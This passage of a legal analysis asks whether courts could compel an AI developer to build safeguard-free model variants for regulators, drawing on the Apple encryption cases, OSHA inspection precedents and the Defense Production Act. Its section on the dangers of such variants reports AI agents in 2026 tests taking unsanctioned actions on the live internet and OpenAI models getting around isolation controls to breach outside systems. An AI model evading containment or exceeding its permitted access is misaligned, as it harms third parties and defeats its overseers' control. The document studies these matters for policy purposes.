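Congress had already legislated on a related subject in the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act of 1994 (CALEA), which requires telephone carriers to ensure that investigators with legal authority can intercept communications on their networks. But CALEA does not authorise law-enforcement agencies to require "any specific design of equipment, facilities, services, features, or system configurations". It exempts "information services", which include electronic messaging. A carrier need not decrypt a customer's communications unless the carrier supplied the encryption and has the information needed to decrypt them.

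Both sides in Brooklyn agreed that CALEA did not itself require Apple to unlock phones. They disagreed about whether it prevented a court from requiring this under the All Writs Act. Orenstein concluded that it did, though he called this "a close call". CALEA and related statutes set out in detail which companies must help investigators and how. The laws on wiretaps and pen registers, for example, expressly require private companies to assist, whereas the rule on search warrants does not. He took the omission as a sign that Congress had decided against such a duty. His view of powers that Congress declines to grant would have been enough to support the ruling without this alternative ground.

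The California prosecutors replied that CALEA covers intercepting communications in transit, whereas the FBI wanted data already stored on a phone. They also argued that the design provision restricts only what "this subchapter" authorises agencies to do, so it does not limit the courts' separate power. They added that the order did not dictate a specific design, because Apple could choose how to comply. Apple rejected that last claim as baseless, since the order listed the functions the new software had to have.

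The government was probably right about the wording of the design provision, because a statute that declines to give agencies a power does not necessarily forbid courts from using one they already have. Apple's stronger argument was based on surveillance law as a whole, but it succeeds only if that law is complete enough to imply a prohibition.

Prosecutors said that the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, had set a high bar for such an implication. They cited a footnote in *The Company v. United States* (2003) for the rule that other legislation displaces the All Writs Act only if it is so intricate that it leaves "no gap to fill". But the court in that case refused to let the government turn a car's OnStar system, which connects drivers to an assistance service, into a listening device. The wiretap law requires that a company's help interfere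 with its service as little as possible, and the eavesdropping would have cut off the customer's service altogether.

### How Orenstein weighed the three factors

Orenstein also held that, even if the Act allowed the order, none of the three factors supported it. Apple was too far removed from the crime, because Feng had used his own phone, whereas the gamblers in the 1977 case had used the telephone company's lines. The government replied that Feng owned only the hardware and licensed the software from Apple. Orenstein answered that the licence barred Feng from renting or reselling the software, which had nothing to do with his selling methamphetamine. He added that if a software licence were enough, the government could force the maker of any internet-connected device to help monitor its users.

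The government also argued that Apple was thwarting the warrant. Orenstein thought Apple was only declining to help, whereas the telephone company had kept agents from using its property to do a job they could otherwise have done themselves.

Judge Orenstein's treatment of the burden on Apple is more open to dispute. He accepted that unlocking one phone running iOS 7 took little work, and that the burden would be reasonable if only unreimbursed costs counted. But he also counted the burden of making Apple bypass the security it promised its customers, which it would not normally do, and he saw no reason to doubt that its objection was sincere. He also looked beyond Feng's phone to the 70 earlier unlockings, the dozen pending cases and the government's clear intention to request more unlockings.

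To test the limits of the government's theory, Orenstein asked whether a court could order a drug maker that opposed capital punishment to supply drugs for an execution. Prosecutors had no answer at the hearing, and later wrote that the answer would depend on the law and facts of such a case. This made him doubt that the theory had any limit.

The government had contradicted itself on whether Apple's help was necessary. In July 2015, prosecutors in another Brooklyn case had said that Homeland Security technicians had a tool that could get past an iPhone's passcode. When asked about this, the government said that the tool worked on some phones and might destroy the data on Feng's. Orenstein held that the government had not met its burden of proof, though its explanation may well have been true.

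His ruling was the first to question whether the Act supported this kind of order. Other judges had ordered phone makers to unlock devices, in some cases without hearing opposing arguments.

### Six to ten engineers

Apple estimated that the San Bernardino software would take six to ten employees two to four weeks. That is between 12 and 40 weeks of one person's time. The U.S. Attorney's Office replied that Apple had 100,000 employees and more than $200 billion in annual revenue, and that the work might take as few as six employees as little as two weeks. It also offered to pay Apple's reasonable costs. Even four weeks was much shorter than the four months of development that had counted in Sonicblue's favour. If labour had been the only burden, Apple would probably have lost on this factor.

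Apple objected mainly to the software's existence. Erik Neuenschwander, an Apple engineer, told the court that once the software existed, adapting it to another phone of the same model would probably take only minutes. Prosecutors replied that Apple would tie the software to the unique identifier of Farook's phone, and that an altered copy would not run without a new signature from Apple.

The signature requirement addresses much of the concern about a thief who gets only the code, but not the concern about further court orders. Comey told Congress that the FBI would "of course" return to the courts in future cases, and each new order could have required Apple to sign another version. Prosecutors argued that the burden of future orders was irrelevant, because the Supreme Court in *New York Telephone* had considered only the order before it even though it expected more to follow. In response,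 Apple could cite a Ninth Circuit decision that had assessed the risk of a telephone trace together with the risk from other court-ordered traces.

In a footnote, prosecutors offered to let Apple, if it preferred, hand over its source code and electronic signature so that the FBI could try to write the software itself. There was some precedent for such a demand. In 2014 another appeals court had upheld sanctions against an email company that failed to comply with an order to assist surveillance, including by handing over its private encryption key. The alternative would have compelled Apple to produce existing material rather than write new software, yet Apple regarded it as a threat with "catastrophic security implications". A company may thus prefer to build a dangerous tool under its own control rather than give the government the means to build it.

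The other factors were also closer calls than in the Brooklyn case. Prosecutors said that Apple was connected to the phone because it controlled what software could run on it and had designed the barriers that kept the FBI out. Apple replied that it neither owned nor possessed the phone, had no existing way into it and had no connection to a crime that was already over. On necessity, Apple asked why the FBI had not sought help from other agencies. It also noted that the FBI had arranged for the password to Farook's online storage account to be changed, which Comey admitted was a mistake. Prosecutors said that the change had made no difference and that the FBI could not get into the phone without Apple.

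### Whether courts had ordered programming before

Apple told the court that no judge had ever used the Act to make a private company build software for the government. Prosecutors said this was false and relied on *Mountain Bell*, a 1980 Ninth Circuit decision. In that case, the court upheld an order requiring a telephone company to trace incoming calls, which meant programming twelve computers. The company had objected that the work would tie up staff and equipment, raise the risk of malfunctions and damage its relationship with customers. *Mountain Bell* was binding in California but not in Brooklyn, and Orenstein did not mention it.

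Apple said that the programming in *Mountain Bell* meant a technician typing at a teletypewriter, and that in a similar Third Circuit case of 1979 it took less than a minute. The telephone companies already had tracing systems, which they used to find faults and identify nuisance callers. Prosecutors replied that even if the tracing programs were quick to enter, someone must have spent longer developing them. That does not help the prosecutors much, because the companies had developed the programs for their own purposes before any court became involved.

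*Mountain Bell* is therefore good authority for making a company configure a system it already has, even if doing so somewhat burdens its operations, but weaker authority for making it design a new one. The Ninth Circuit also called its holding "a narrow one" and warned against the "wholesale imposition" of duties on third parties through search warrants.

Prosecutors found a closer match in *Gonzales v. Google* (2006), which concerned a subpoena for web search data. Google would have had to spend up to eight days of engineering time writing new code to extract and format the data, and the judge thought payment could make up for the burden. But the case did not involve the All Writs Act, and Google was extracting information from its existing systems. Like the database cases in ordinary discovery, it shows that a court may require a company to write some new code to retrieve data it already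 has. Apple would have had to create a product it had chosen not to make, in order to remove a protection.

### Conscription and the Fifth Amendment

Apple also raised two constitutional objections. It argued that an order to write code compels speech, and that conscripting its engineers would violate the Fifth Amendment, which forbids the federal government from depriving anyone of liberty without due process of law. Apple said the order would force individual citizens to work in a secure facility for several weeks, on a mission contrary to their values and the company's.

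Prosecutors replied that Apple was already receiving due process in court, and that no precedent recognised a right not to develop source code. The due process argument was probably Apple's weakest. Apple cited *Obergefell v. Hodges*, the 2015 decision on same-sex marriage, for the idea that due process protects personal autonomy, but that case has little in common with an engineering order to a corporation. The objection would be more serious if a court tried to force a particular engineer to do the work after she had refused, but Pym's order was addressed to Apple.

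### How the cases ended

Neither dispute reached an appeals court. On 10 March 2016 prosecutors told Pym that the FBI could not unlock Farook's phone without Apple. On 28 March they reported that the FBI had unlocked it without Apple's help. The next day, the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Order Vacating February 16, 2016 Order* (2016) withdrew the original order, so Pym never ruled on Apple's objections. The episode also supports Orenstein's caution about necessity, because the government's claim that it needed Apple was wrong, whether or not the government believed it.

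In Brooklyn, prosecutors asked a district judge to overrule Orenstein. In April 2016 someone gave them the passcode to Feng's phone, and they withdrew the application before the judge decided.

Orenstein acknowledged that a ruling like his was "plainly not controlling in other cases", so later judges need not follow his reasoning. In 2017 the Third Circuit relied on *New York Telephone* to uphold an order under the Act requiring a criminal suspect to decrypt his own devices. That decision makes it harder to argue that the Act does not apply to encryption. It did not settle the San Bernardino question, because the suspect only had to unlock his devices, not create anything new.

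## Whether a regulator could use the All Writs Act against an AI developer

In Brooklyn, the government had a warrant to search Feng's phone before it asked for Apple's help. A regulator that wants to test an AI model usually has nothing comparable. It may not suspect the developer of breaking any law, and it may have no case before a court.

### What the regulator would need first

The All Writs Act gives power to courts, which can use it only to support jurisdiction they have from another source. In *United States of America v. Tablie* (1999), the government relied on this limit when it appealed against the use of the Act to cancel a man's conviction. The Second Circuit explained that the Act "does not confer an independent basis of jurisdiction". In *Fields v. United States*, the D.C. Circuit applied the same rule to a man who wanted a court in Washington to do what he thought several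 other courts should have done.

CAISI would therefore need a proceeding that some other law allows before it could ask a judge to make OpenAI train a variant. A pending lawsuit accusing the developer of breaking a safety law would probably be enough. An action to enforce a subpoena might be, but the judge would have to accept that creating a new model helps to enforce a demand for existing material. No court appears to have used the Act to turn an agency's subpoena into an order to build something.

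A regulator with inspection powers could instead seek an administrative warrant, which lets officials enter a business to check for hazards or regulatory violations. In *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the federal Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) needs such a warrant when an employer refuses entry. OSHA can get one by pointing to specific signs of a violation or by showing that it chose the workplace under reasonable general standards. It does not need the evidence police would need to search for proof of a crime.

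In *Donovan v. Enterprise Foundry, Inc.* (1984), the First Circuit upheld a warrant to inspect a Maine foundry that OSHA had picked through its scheduling system for dangerous industries. The court explained that warrants stop overzealous inspectors from choosing targets arbitrarily. An AI regulator could adopt a similar plan, such as inspecting every new model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, without having to suspect any particular developer of wrongdoing.

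A regulator would still need a statute allowing it to inspect AI developers. In *In the Matter of Establishment Inspection of Keokuk Steel Castings* (1981), the Eighth Circuit upheld a warrant for the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a research body that enforces no rules. Its purpose resembles CAISI's, but Congress had expressly given it the same powers of entry and inspection as the Labor Department, and CAISI has no such powers.

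The White House's framework for vetting models may not help a regulator either. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* claims that the administration set up the framework without legislation or any other legal authority. Protect Democracy is an advocacy group, and the administration has not disclosed its legal basis. If the group is right, the framework gives courts no proceeding that an All Writs Act order could support.

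### The sampling devices at Plum Creek

If Congress gave an AI regulator inspection powers and the regulator obtained a warrant, the closest precedent for what it could demand under the All Writs Act would be a case about a Montana lumber company.

In January 1978, an OSHA inspector visited the Plum Creek Lumber Company's plants in Columbia Falls after an explosion injured two employees. He saw other apparent hazards, received three complaints from workers and found records of accidents that protective equipment might have prevented. Two weeks later he returned with an industrial hygienist. They planned to ask workers to wear dosimeters to record noise, each about the size of a packet of cigarettes, and air-sampling pumps about twice as large. Plum Creek would not allow either, and later argued in court that the devices could distract workers or catch in moving machinery.

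OSHA obtained a warrant, which Plum Creek refused to obey, and then a second one that expressly covered air sampling and noise testing. Plum Creek sued. When the court declined to keep the inspectors out, the company posted notices saying that wearing the testing devices was against its policy. The inspectors asked 22 employees to wear them. Sixteen refused and three changed shifts, leaving three, too few for a conclusive result. OSHA asked the court to make Plum Creek withdraw its policy.

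In *Plum Creek Lumber Co. v. Hutton* (1978), the U.S. District Court for the District of Montana refused to issue the order, although Judge Russell Smith agreed with OSHA about the devices. He doubted that they were dangerous, since a witness who had often seen them in use knew of no accident, and he found that a reasonable employer would allow them. But he could not rule out an accident, for which Plum Creek would have to pay, and no statute or regulation required the company to take that risk. He wrote that his agreement with the inspectors "adds neither to OSHA's power nor to the court's".

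OSHA appealed, relying on the All Writs Act and *New York Telephone*. In *Plum Creek Lumber Company v. Hutton* (1979), the Ninth Circuit upheld the warrants but agreed with Smith that he could not order the company to change its policy. The Ninth Circuit said the Act lets a court order a third party to give investigators "nonburdensome technical assistance", but does not give courts a "roving commission" to make a company under investigation accept extra risks because inspectors want it to.

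The court distinguished *New York Telephone* because the telephone company regularly used the equipment for its own purposes and the government had promised to pay it in full, whereas Plum Creek used none of OSHA's devices and would bear the cost of any accident. OSHA could also take its measurements by placing a stationary sampler near a noisy machine, or by having an inspector wear the device and follow a worker around. OSHA said that an inspection would take five times as long if workers did not wear the devices. In the court's view, the Act did not authorise judges to order help merely to make an investigation more efficient.

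OSHA had asked for much less than an AI regulator would in demands 5 and 6. Plum Creek would only have had to stop forbidding its employees to wear the devices, not build them, pay for them or make anyone wear them. If the Act does not allow even that, it is hard to see how it could allow an order to train a model. A regulator's best answer would be that the Ninth Circuit relied partly on OSHA having other methods available, so the decision may not apply where no other method exists.

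The regulator could also cite *Mountain Bell*, in which the same appeals court upheld an order to trace telephone calls a year after *Plum Creek*. The two decisions are compatible because the telephone company was an outsider that already traced calls for its own reasons. But a developer that makes helpful-only models for its own tests also already does what the regulator is asking for, so *Plum Creek* is less decisive against the regulator.

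### How OSHA changed its rule

Other courts soon disagreed with *Plum Creek*, and the Eighth Circuit said so expressly in *Keokuk*. The workplace-safety statute allowed inspections "in a reasonable manner", and the court thought this covered sampling devices if employees could choose whether to wear them. It therefore did not need the All Writs Act. The employer had also offered no evidence that the devices were dangerous.

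OSHA lost again later that year. In *In the Matter of Establishment Inspection of Metro-East Manufacturing Company* (1981), the Seventh Circuit considered two foundries that had refused to let employees wear air pumps, one of them even after nine employees and their union representative had agreed in writing. OSHA's inspection rule let its officers take environmental samples and use "reasonable investigative techniques", but it didn't mention devices worn by employees. The majority said it was debatable whether the rule covered them and held that employers had not been given fair warning. It added that OSHA could easily have amended the rule after the first *Plum Creek* decision in 1978. The dissenting judge thought the rule was clear because OSHA had read it to cover such devices for almost ten years.

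OSHA then took the majority's advice. In February 1982 it issued *Personal Sampling Devices*, which interpreted the existing rule to cover the devices. In December, after inviting public comments, it amended the rule's text in a final rule under the same title. The current version, OSHA's *Conduct of inspections*, expressly lets inspectors attach "dosimeters, pumps, badges and other similar devices" to employees.

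In *Service Foundry Co., Inc. v. Donovan* (1983), the Fifth Circuit became the first appeals court to consider the new rule, and upheld it. The court found that the devices were a reasonable way to inspect a foundry in Louisiana. The company argued that they would turn its workers into government inspectors. The court replied that the devices measured the air and noise around the workers and required no judgement from them. It noted that the foundry used similar devices to keep legally required records. It also held that OSHA didn't have to show that less intrusive methods would fail, although the existence of other methods had helped the company win in *Plum Creek*.

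A year later, Enterprise Foundry lost a similar dispute in the First Circuit, which noted that OSHA had adopted the rule in response to *Plum Creek* and *Metro-East*. The court required the employer to show that special circumstances made the devices unreasonable in its workplace. The foundry's president had said only that the devices had been burdensome six years earlier, and the court ordered the company held in contempt. Senior Judge Cowen, who wrote the opinion, dissented from the contempt order because the company had followed its lawyers' advice.

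OSHA won these cases without a new statute because Congress had already given it general powers to inspect workplaces and to make rules about inspections. It only had to name the technique in a rule. An AI regulator with similar powers could write a rule that lists unfiltered access to a model, or fine-tuning a copy of it, as inspection techniques. Judges would still ask whether the technique was reasonable, but they would not need the All Writs Act as the source of the power.

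The comparison is weaker for demands 5 and 6. OSHA brought its own devices, and the employer only had to let willing workers wear them. Switching off a filter or letting the regulator modify a copy is similar cooperation, though it carries greater risks. Making a helpful-only variant is more like manufacturing the dosimeter, which the OSHA rule does not require. A regulator would probably need a statute that expressly authorized it to require such work.

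### The developer's connection to its model

Without such a statute or rule, a judge would have to apply the three New York Telephone factors to Oakmere, the fictional developer. The regulator's strongest point is Oakmere's connection to the matter. Orenstein thought Apple was too far removed from Feng's crime, but here the regulator is investigating Oakmere's own product. Oakmere trained the model that the regulator wants to test, runs it on its own servers and decides what it will refuse to do.

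However, *Plum Creek* shows that a close connection may not be enough. OSHA lost even though the noise and fumes it wanted to measure came from Plum Creek's own plants and affected the company's own workers. The Ninth Circuit also seemed more willing to order help from an outsider than from the company under investigation. One explanation is that an outsider's help is usually limited and paid for, whereas that company would be helping to build a case against itself. But the court's stated concern was the extra risk, and it did not offer this explanation.

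The factor is also hard to apply to a safety test. The telephone company's lines were being used to commit a crime, but Oakmere may have done nothing wrong. If Oakmere declined to train a variant, the regulator could still test the ordinary model. The regulator would therefore have to persuade the judge that its warrant covers what the model could do if it didn't refuse requests, as well as how the product behaves.

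### What a variant costs to make

Developers' reports from 2025 and 2026 describe tests on helpful-only models, but no public figure seems to exist for the staff time or computing power needed to make one. The effort therefore cannot be compared directly with Apple's estimate of 12 to 40 weeks of one person's work.

The cost probably depends on how the developer makes the variant. The developer could return to a checkpoint from before the refusal training and repeat the rest of post-training without it, which might take a lot of computing power if refusal training came early. Or it could fine-tune the finished model to stop refusing, which should usually be cheaper but might leave some refusals in place or make the model worse at other things. Either way, engineers would have to check that the variant was still as capable as the original, because a low score might only mean that the fine-tuning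 had damaged the model.

Indirect evidence suggests that the largest developers could manage the cost. Anthropic tested helpful-only variants of four models in its influence-campaign study alone. OpenAI's technical report on an incident in July 2026 described tests with some safeguards disabled as "routine". According to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, the company had both disabled filters and reduced the models' refusals of cyber requests. A developer with an established process might need much less labour than Apple expected to need, since Apple had no existing version of its software to start from. But even an established process could be expensive, and a judge would want a sworn estimate from the developer's engineers.

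Smaller companies could make a stronger argument about cost. In its *Brief of Amicus Curiae ACT* (2016), filed in support of Apple, the trade group ACT | The App Association stressed that most companies in the app industry were startups or small businesses. It warned that, under the government's theory, the government could make any of them write code to help an investigation. OpenAI or Google could hardly claim that a few weeks of engineering would threaten its business, especially if the government paid, but a startup might have only a few engineers and no spare computing power. But if the startup had built its product on a model whose weights anyone can download, the regulator might not need its help.

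Apple objected mainly to making the software at all, and a developer's own practice matters more to that objection. The telephone company's own use of pen registers counted against it, as did Service Foundry's use of its own sampling devices. Plum Creek used no such devices, which helped its case. A developer that routinely makes helpful-only models for its own safety tests would find it difficult to argue that making another was contrary to its values.

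Such a developer would resemble the telephone company more than Apple on this point, but not exactly. The telephone company was a public utility with a legal duty to serve, and its pen registers already existed, whereas a helpful-only variant has to be made separately for each model. Past cooperation does not settle the matter either. The Brooklyn prosecutors listed three completed cases in which Apple had obeyed an order under the Act without objecting, yet Orenstein still counted Apple's unwillingness as part of the burden. A developer could similarly say that it makes these variants only for tests it controls and shares them only with testers it trusts.

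Oakmere has made one helpful-only variant, of last year's model, so its claim that the work is offensive would be weak. Its claim that the work is costly might be stronger if the engineers who made that variant have left or the company's training methods have changed.

| | Had the company done this for itself? | Did the government have another way? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| New York Telephone: help install pen registers | Yes, routinely | Not in practice | Order upheld |
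| Plum Creek: let workers wear sampling devices | No | Yes, but OSHA said it would take five times as long | Order refused |
| San Bernardino: write software to get around a phone's protections | No | Yes, as it turned out | Order withdrawn |
| Demand 5: make a helpful-only variant of the current model | Once, for last year's model | Perhaps, if the regulator can modify a copy | Undecided |
| Demand 6: fine-tune a variant to the regulator's specification | No | Perhaps, if the regulator can modify a copy | Undecided |

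Demand 6 would be a much heavier burden. A regulator might, for instance, want the model to have extra training in biology, to find out how capable a skilled attacker could make it. That could give the variant dangerous abilities that the original lacks, and Oakmere's own helpful-only model would not be a precedent for it. The work would also be hard to limit. Apple would have finished once its software worked, but Oakmere's engineers might have to train one variant after another until the regulator was satisfied with the scores.

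### Whether the regulator could do the work itself

A regulator that could fine-tune a copy of the model itself would not need Oakmere to do it. Under *Plum Creek*, the regulator would have to explain why its own staff could not do the work. Showing that Oakmere's engineers would be faster would not be enough. It might also have to explain why it could not use the year-old checkpoint or test the current model with its filters off.

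Testing an old checkpoint or an unfiltered model could give a worse answer, because the checkpoint may be less capable and the unfiltered model may still refuse. But the Ninth Circuit counted stationary samplers as an alternative to worn devices, even though they were worse because they don't move with the worker. The regulator would probably have to show that court that the other tests could not answer its question at all. Anthropic's influence-campaign test, which the fully trained models all refused, might help it do so.

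Oakmere could strengthen the regulator's case for making it build the variant if it argued that its weights were too valuable to leave its servers. The regulator could reply that, without the weights, it had no way to build the variant itself. Apple faced a similar choice when prosecutors proposed taking its source code instead of having Apple write the software. Oakmere could avoid the problem by letting the regulator's engineers build the variant on its premises, if the regulator had engineers who could do so.

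A regulator's shortage of money or staff is a more doubtful reason to order a developer to help. Even with a bigger budget, the FBI could not have installed its pen registers unnoticed without the telephone company. A regulator that lacks computing power, by contrast, could rent it or ask Congress for funds. Judges may be reluctant to use the All Writs Act to make up for a small budget, particularly if Congress chose that budget. The regulator would have a better argument if the developer alone had the necessary training code and reproducing it would take years.

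If a regulation expressly authorised the technique, necessity would matter much less. The Fifth Circuit refused to make OSHA prove that gentler methods would fail, and it rejected the argument that OSHA should rely on the foundry's own recent measurements. It said an agency may want to check that a company's equipment and records are accurate, even without evidence of a problem. The same reasoning would let an AI regulator repeat a test that the developer had already run.

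### The danger of the variant as a burden

In *Plum Creek*, even a slight chance that a device might catch in machinery counted against the order. A model without refusals creates more serious risks. Someone could steal its weights, an authorised user could misuse it, or it could cause harm during the test. Two incidents in July 2026 show that the last risk is real, including when a government body runs the test.

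From 25 to 28 July, the British AI Security Institute (AISI) ran cybersecurity tests on AI agents. According to AISI, agents in 10 of 122 runs took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations on the live internet. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI declared a security incident and contained it within about an hour of discovering it. According to its technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026), the attempts failed and AISI knew of no real-world harm.

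The institute was running GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers, the filters that block misuse, switched off. Mythos 5 comes with the relevant safeguards lifted. Scientific American reports that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access, so they did not break out of their test environment. The incident therefore reflects the test setup as much as the missing safeguards. A judge could reduce the risk by requiring the regulator to keep a variant offline.

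The other, more serious incident happened at a developer, OpenAI. During internal tests, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them from the internet. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), they also reached other outside systems, including a Modal Labs customer's. A monitoring tool had alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on 27 June, but staff decided they did not need to stop the evaluation.

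OpenAI describes the missing safeguards only in general terms. Its technical report says that such evaluations run with "certain safeguards disabled", and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the models were "operating under reduced safeguards". Secondary accounts are more specific. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* lists reduced refusals and disabled classifiers. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* also reports disabled classifiers, and adds that OpenAI had disabled monitoring meant to catch an agent acting outside its test environment. The claim about monitoring is less certain, but it matters a good deal for a regulator because testing what a model can do seldom requires turning off monitoring, even when it requires turning off refusals.

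Missing safeguards were also only part of the cause. OpenAI concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (the models pursued aims their developer did not intend) as of security. According to CyberScoop, the company said the behaviour had emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier. A regulator could argue that the danger came from the models' conduct and weak isolation, and would have existed even without a court-ordered variant. Oakmere could answer that refusals and filters exist to limit the damage when a model behaves badly.

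Both incidents involved agents with tools and some route to the internet. A helpful-only model that only answers written questions about biology, on a computer with no outside connection, has no comparable opportunity to attack anyone. The main risks would then be theft and misuse, and the incidents provide little evidence about either. A judge would need to know which test the regulator planned before deciding how much weight to give the danger.

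A developer that already keeps helpful-only models accepts some of these risks voluntarily. If it has already made a variant of the same model, making another may add little danger unless the regulator moves the new one somewhere less secure. Oakmere has no such variant of its current model, so demand 5 would create a new model that could be stolen. The demand also doesn't settle who should pay if the test went wrong. The government could reimburse Oakmere's engineering costs, as it did with the telephone company, but that would not cover the losses of a business attacked during a test. An agency would probably need approval from Congress to promise unlimited compensation for such losses.

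Many leading American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, are headquartered in California, where *Plum Creek* binds the federal trial courts. A judge there would probably refuse demand 5 if it rested on the All Writs Act alone, and would almost certainly refuse demand 6. The regulator's chances would be best against a developer that routinely made such variants, if the government paid for the work, the variant stayed on the developer's premises and the regulator could not answer its question with any other test. Even then, the judge could ask why the regulator had not written the requirement into its rules, as OSHA did after *Plum Creek*.

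## The Defense Production Act and the 2026 demand on Anthropic

Unlike the All Writs Act, the Defense Production Act contains an express power to make a company produce something. Congress passed it in 1950, during the Korean War, so that the President could direct private industry for national defence. In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to use it against Anthropic, which would not let the military use its model Claude without restrictions. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude rather than test it, but a regulator would also have to ask whether the Act can make a developer supply its model without limits that the developer chose to impose.

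### What the Act lets the government do

Title I of the Act contains three powers to compel companies, all in 50 U.S.C. § 4511(a). The most familiar is the priority power, which lets the President require a company to fill government orders, called rated orders in the regulations, before those of other customers. The government uses this power regularly, including to buy software. Rozenshtein pointed out in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic* (2026) that using it against Anthropic would have given the Pentagon priority access to the same Claude that everyone else gets.

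The President can also "require acceptance and performance" of a contract by anyone he finds capable of performing it, so a company may have to take on work it would have declined. Finally, he can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defence. The government used this allocation power to ration aluminium and copper during the Korean War, and the Trump and Biden administrations used it to redirect medical supplies, vaccines and test kits during the coronavirus pandemic. According to James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces whose research Rozenshtein cites, the government has otherwise hardly used the power since the 1950s. Its limits are therefore largely untested.

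Other parts of the Act rely on consent or money. In June 2026, for example, President Trump invoked a provision on voluntary agreements between the government and private firms to address bottlenecks in munitions production, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, since revoked, based its reporting duties on the power to gather information in Title VII. The executive branch has therefore already treated AI as within the Act's scope, which would make it harder for a developer to argue that the Act doesn't cover AI at all. But the order is a weak precedent for Title I, because reporting a test result is a much lighter duty than supplying a model. Republicans complained that even the reporting duty was "overreach".

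A President could issue a similar order while the Act remains in force. But such an order, like the FTC's section 6(b), would probably give a regulator only the results of tests that Oakmere, the fictional developer, had already run.

### The Pentagon's demand

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024 in connection with military operations, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). (The Trump administration calls the Defense Department the Department of War.) Anthropic's $200 million contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon originally agreed to both restrictions. But in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that all the department's AI contracts include standard "any lawful use" language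 within 180 days.

On 24 February, Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and threatened to invoke the Act unless the company accepted the new language by that Friday. Anthropic refused on 26 February, a day before the deadline, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

Hegseth's threat was ambiguous. The Pentagon might have wanted the existing Claude without the contractual restrictions, which would correspond to demand 2 on Oakmere, or it might have wanted Anthropic to retrain Claude so that it no longer declined certain tasks, which is closer to demands 5 and 6. Rozenshtein, writing the day after the meeting, thought the first was more likely. The phrase "any lawful use" supports him because it is a contract term rather than a technical specification.

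Dropping the contractual restrictions might not have been enough, because Claude may still refuse a task that the customer's contract permits. A regulator has the same problem when a developer waives its terms of use but leaves the model's refusals in place.

### The same model on different terms

The Commerce Department's regulation on rated orders, 15 C.F.R. § 700.13(c), lets companies reject them on several grounds. A company can refuse if the buyer is "unwilling or unable to meet regularly established terms of sale or payment". It can also refuse an order for "an item not supplied or for a service not performed". Both grounds apply unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise.

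Anthropic could have used either ground. Its restrictions were regular terms of sale, and the Pentagon was unwilling to meet them. Anthropic could also have argued that the restrictions were part of the product, so that Claude without them was something it did not offer to anyone. The government would have answered that the weights and capabilities stayed the same whatever the contract allowed. The government could also have relied on the allocation power, which expressly lets the President set conditions.

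Charlie Bullock, who had earlier analysed how the Act applies to AI, thought neither side's argument was "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein agreed but thought the breadth of the allocation power arguably favoured the government. The regulation also lends the government some support. It treats terms of sale and items not supplied as separate grounds for refusal, which suggests that a seller's terms are not normally part of the item. If so, Anthropic would have had to rely on the ground about terms of sale, which the Commerce Department could have overridden.

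Oakmere would have a weaker case than Anthropic on both demand 2 and demand 3. Oakmere already makes both exceptions for selected outsiders, so it could hardly claim that it never provides the model with those exceptions.

The helpful-only checkpoint in demand 1 is harder to classify. Under the discovery rules, the regulator's strongest point was that the checkpoint already existed. Under the regulation, the test is whether the company supplies it, and Oakmere supplies it to nobody. The same argument would apply to a copy of the weights for the regulator to modify. A developer that already gives helpful-only models to CAISI would find the argument harder to make, although it could distinguish providing something free under a voluntary agreement from selling it.

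### A retrained model

The Act doesn't clearly say whether a company must make a product it doesn't already make, a question that an order to retrain Claude would have raised. Baker notes that the Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have taken the view that it must. The wording gives this view some support, because the power to compel a company to accept a contract depends on whether the President finds it capable of performing the contract, not on whether it has performed a similar one before. Congress also wrote the Act to mobilise industry for war, and it would be less useful for that purpose if a car factory could refuse to build tanks because it had only ever built cars.

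Baker himself doubts that the text requires companies to accept contracts for products they do not ordinarily supply. If Congress meant it to, he writes, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". He is also wary of the allocation power, whose sweeping language he describes as the kind that government lawyers "sneak into legislation when no one is watching".

Rozenshtein finds partial support for Baker's reading in the rule that companies may reject orders for items they do not supply. But the exception to that rule counts against Baker's reading. The Commerce Department can direct a company to accept such an order, so it must believe that the Act allows this. A court could disagree, since a department cannot expand its own powers by regulation. Still, the rule would give a developer little protection against a government determined to use the Act, because that government could waive it.

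The government could also cite the text of the Act's definition of "services", which includes the "development" of a "critical technology item". Retraining a frontier model could plausibly count. This would rebut a developer's claim that the Act covers only physical goods or finished products. But it doesn't settle Baker's objection, because the definition doesn't establish whether a company must perform a service it has never offered.

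### The major questions doctrine

A developer would probably also invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts are sceptical when the executive branch claims a vastly important power from ambiguous statutory text. In February 2026, the Supreme Court applied the doctrine in holding that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President "regulate" imports in an emergency, does not let him impose tariffs. As Endrias and Rozenshtein recount in *Pentagon’s Anthropic Designation Won’t Survive First Contact with Legal System* (2026), Chief Justice Roberts found no exception to the doctrine for emergency or national-security statutes. He also treated the lack of historical precedent for the tariffs as a "telling indication" that the President had exceeded his authority.

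Roberts wrote that part of the opinion for only three justices, so it carries less weight than a majority opinion would. The Defense Production Act also differs from the tariff statute in a way that helps the government. Congress plainly meant the Act to let Presidents direct private companies, so a court could not call compulsion itself a surprising use of that law.

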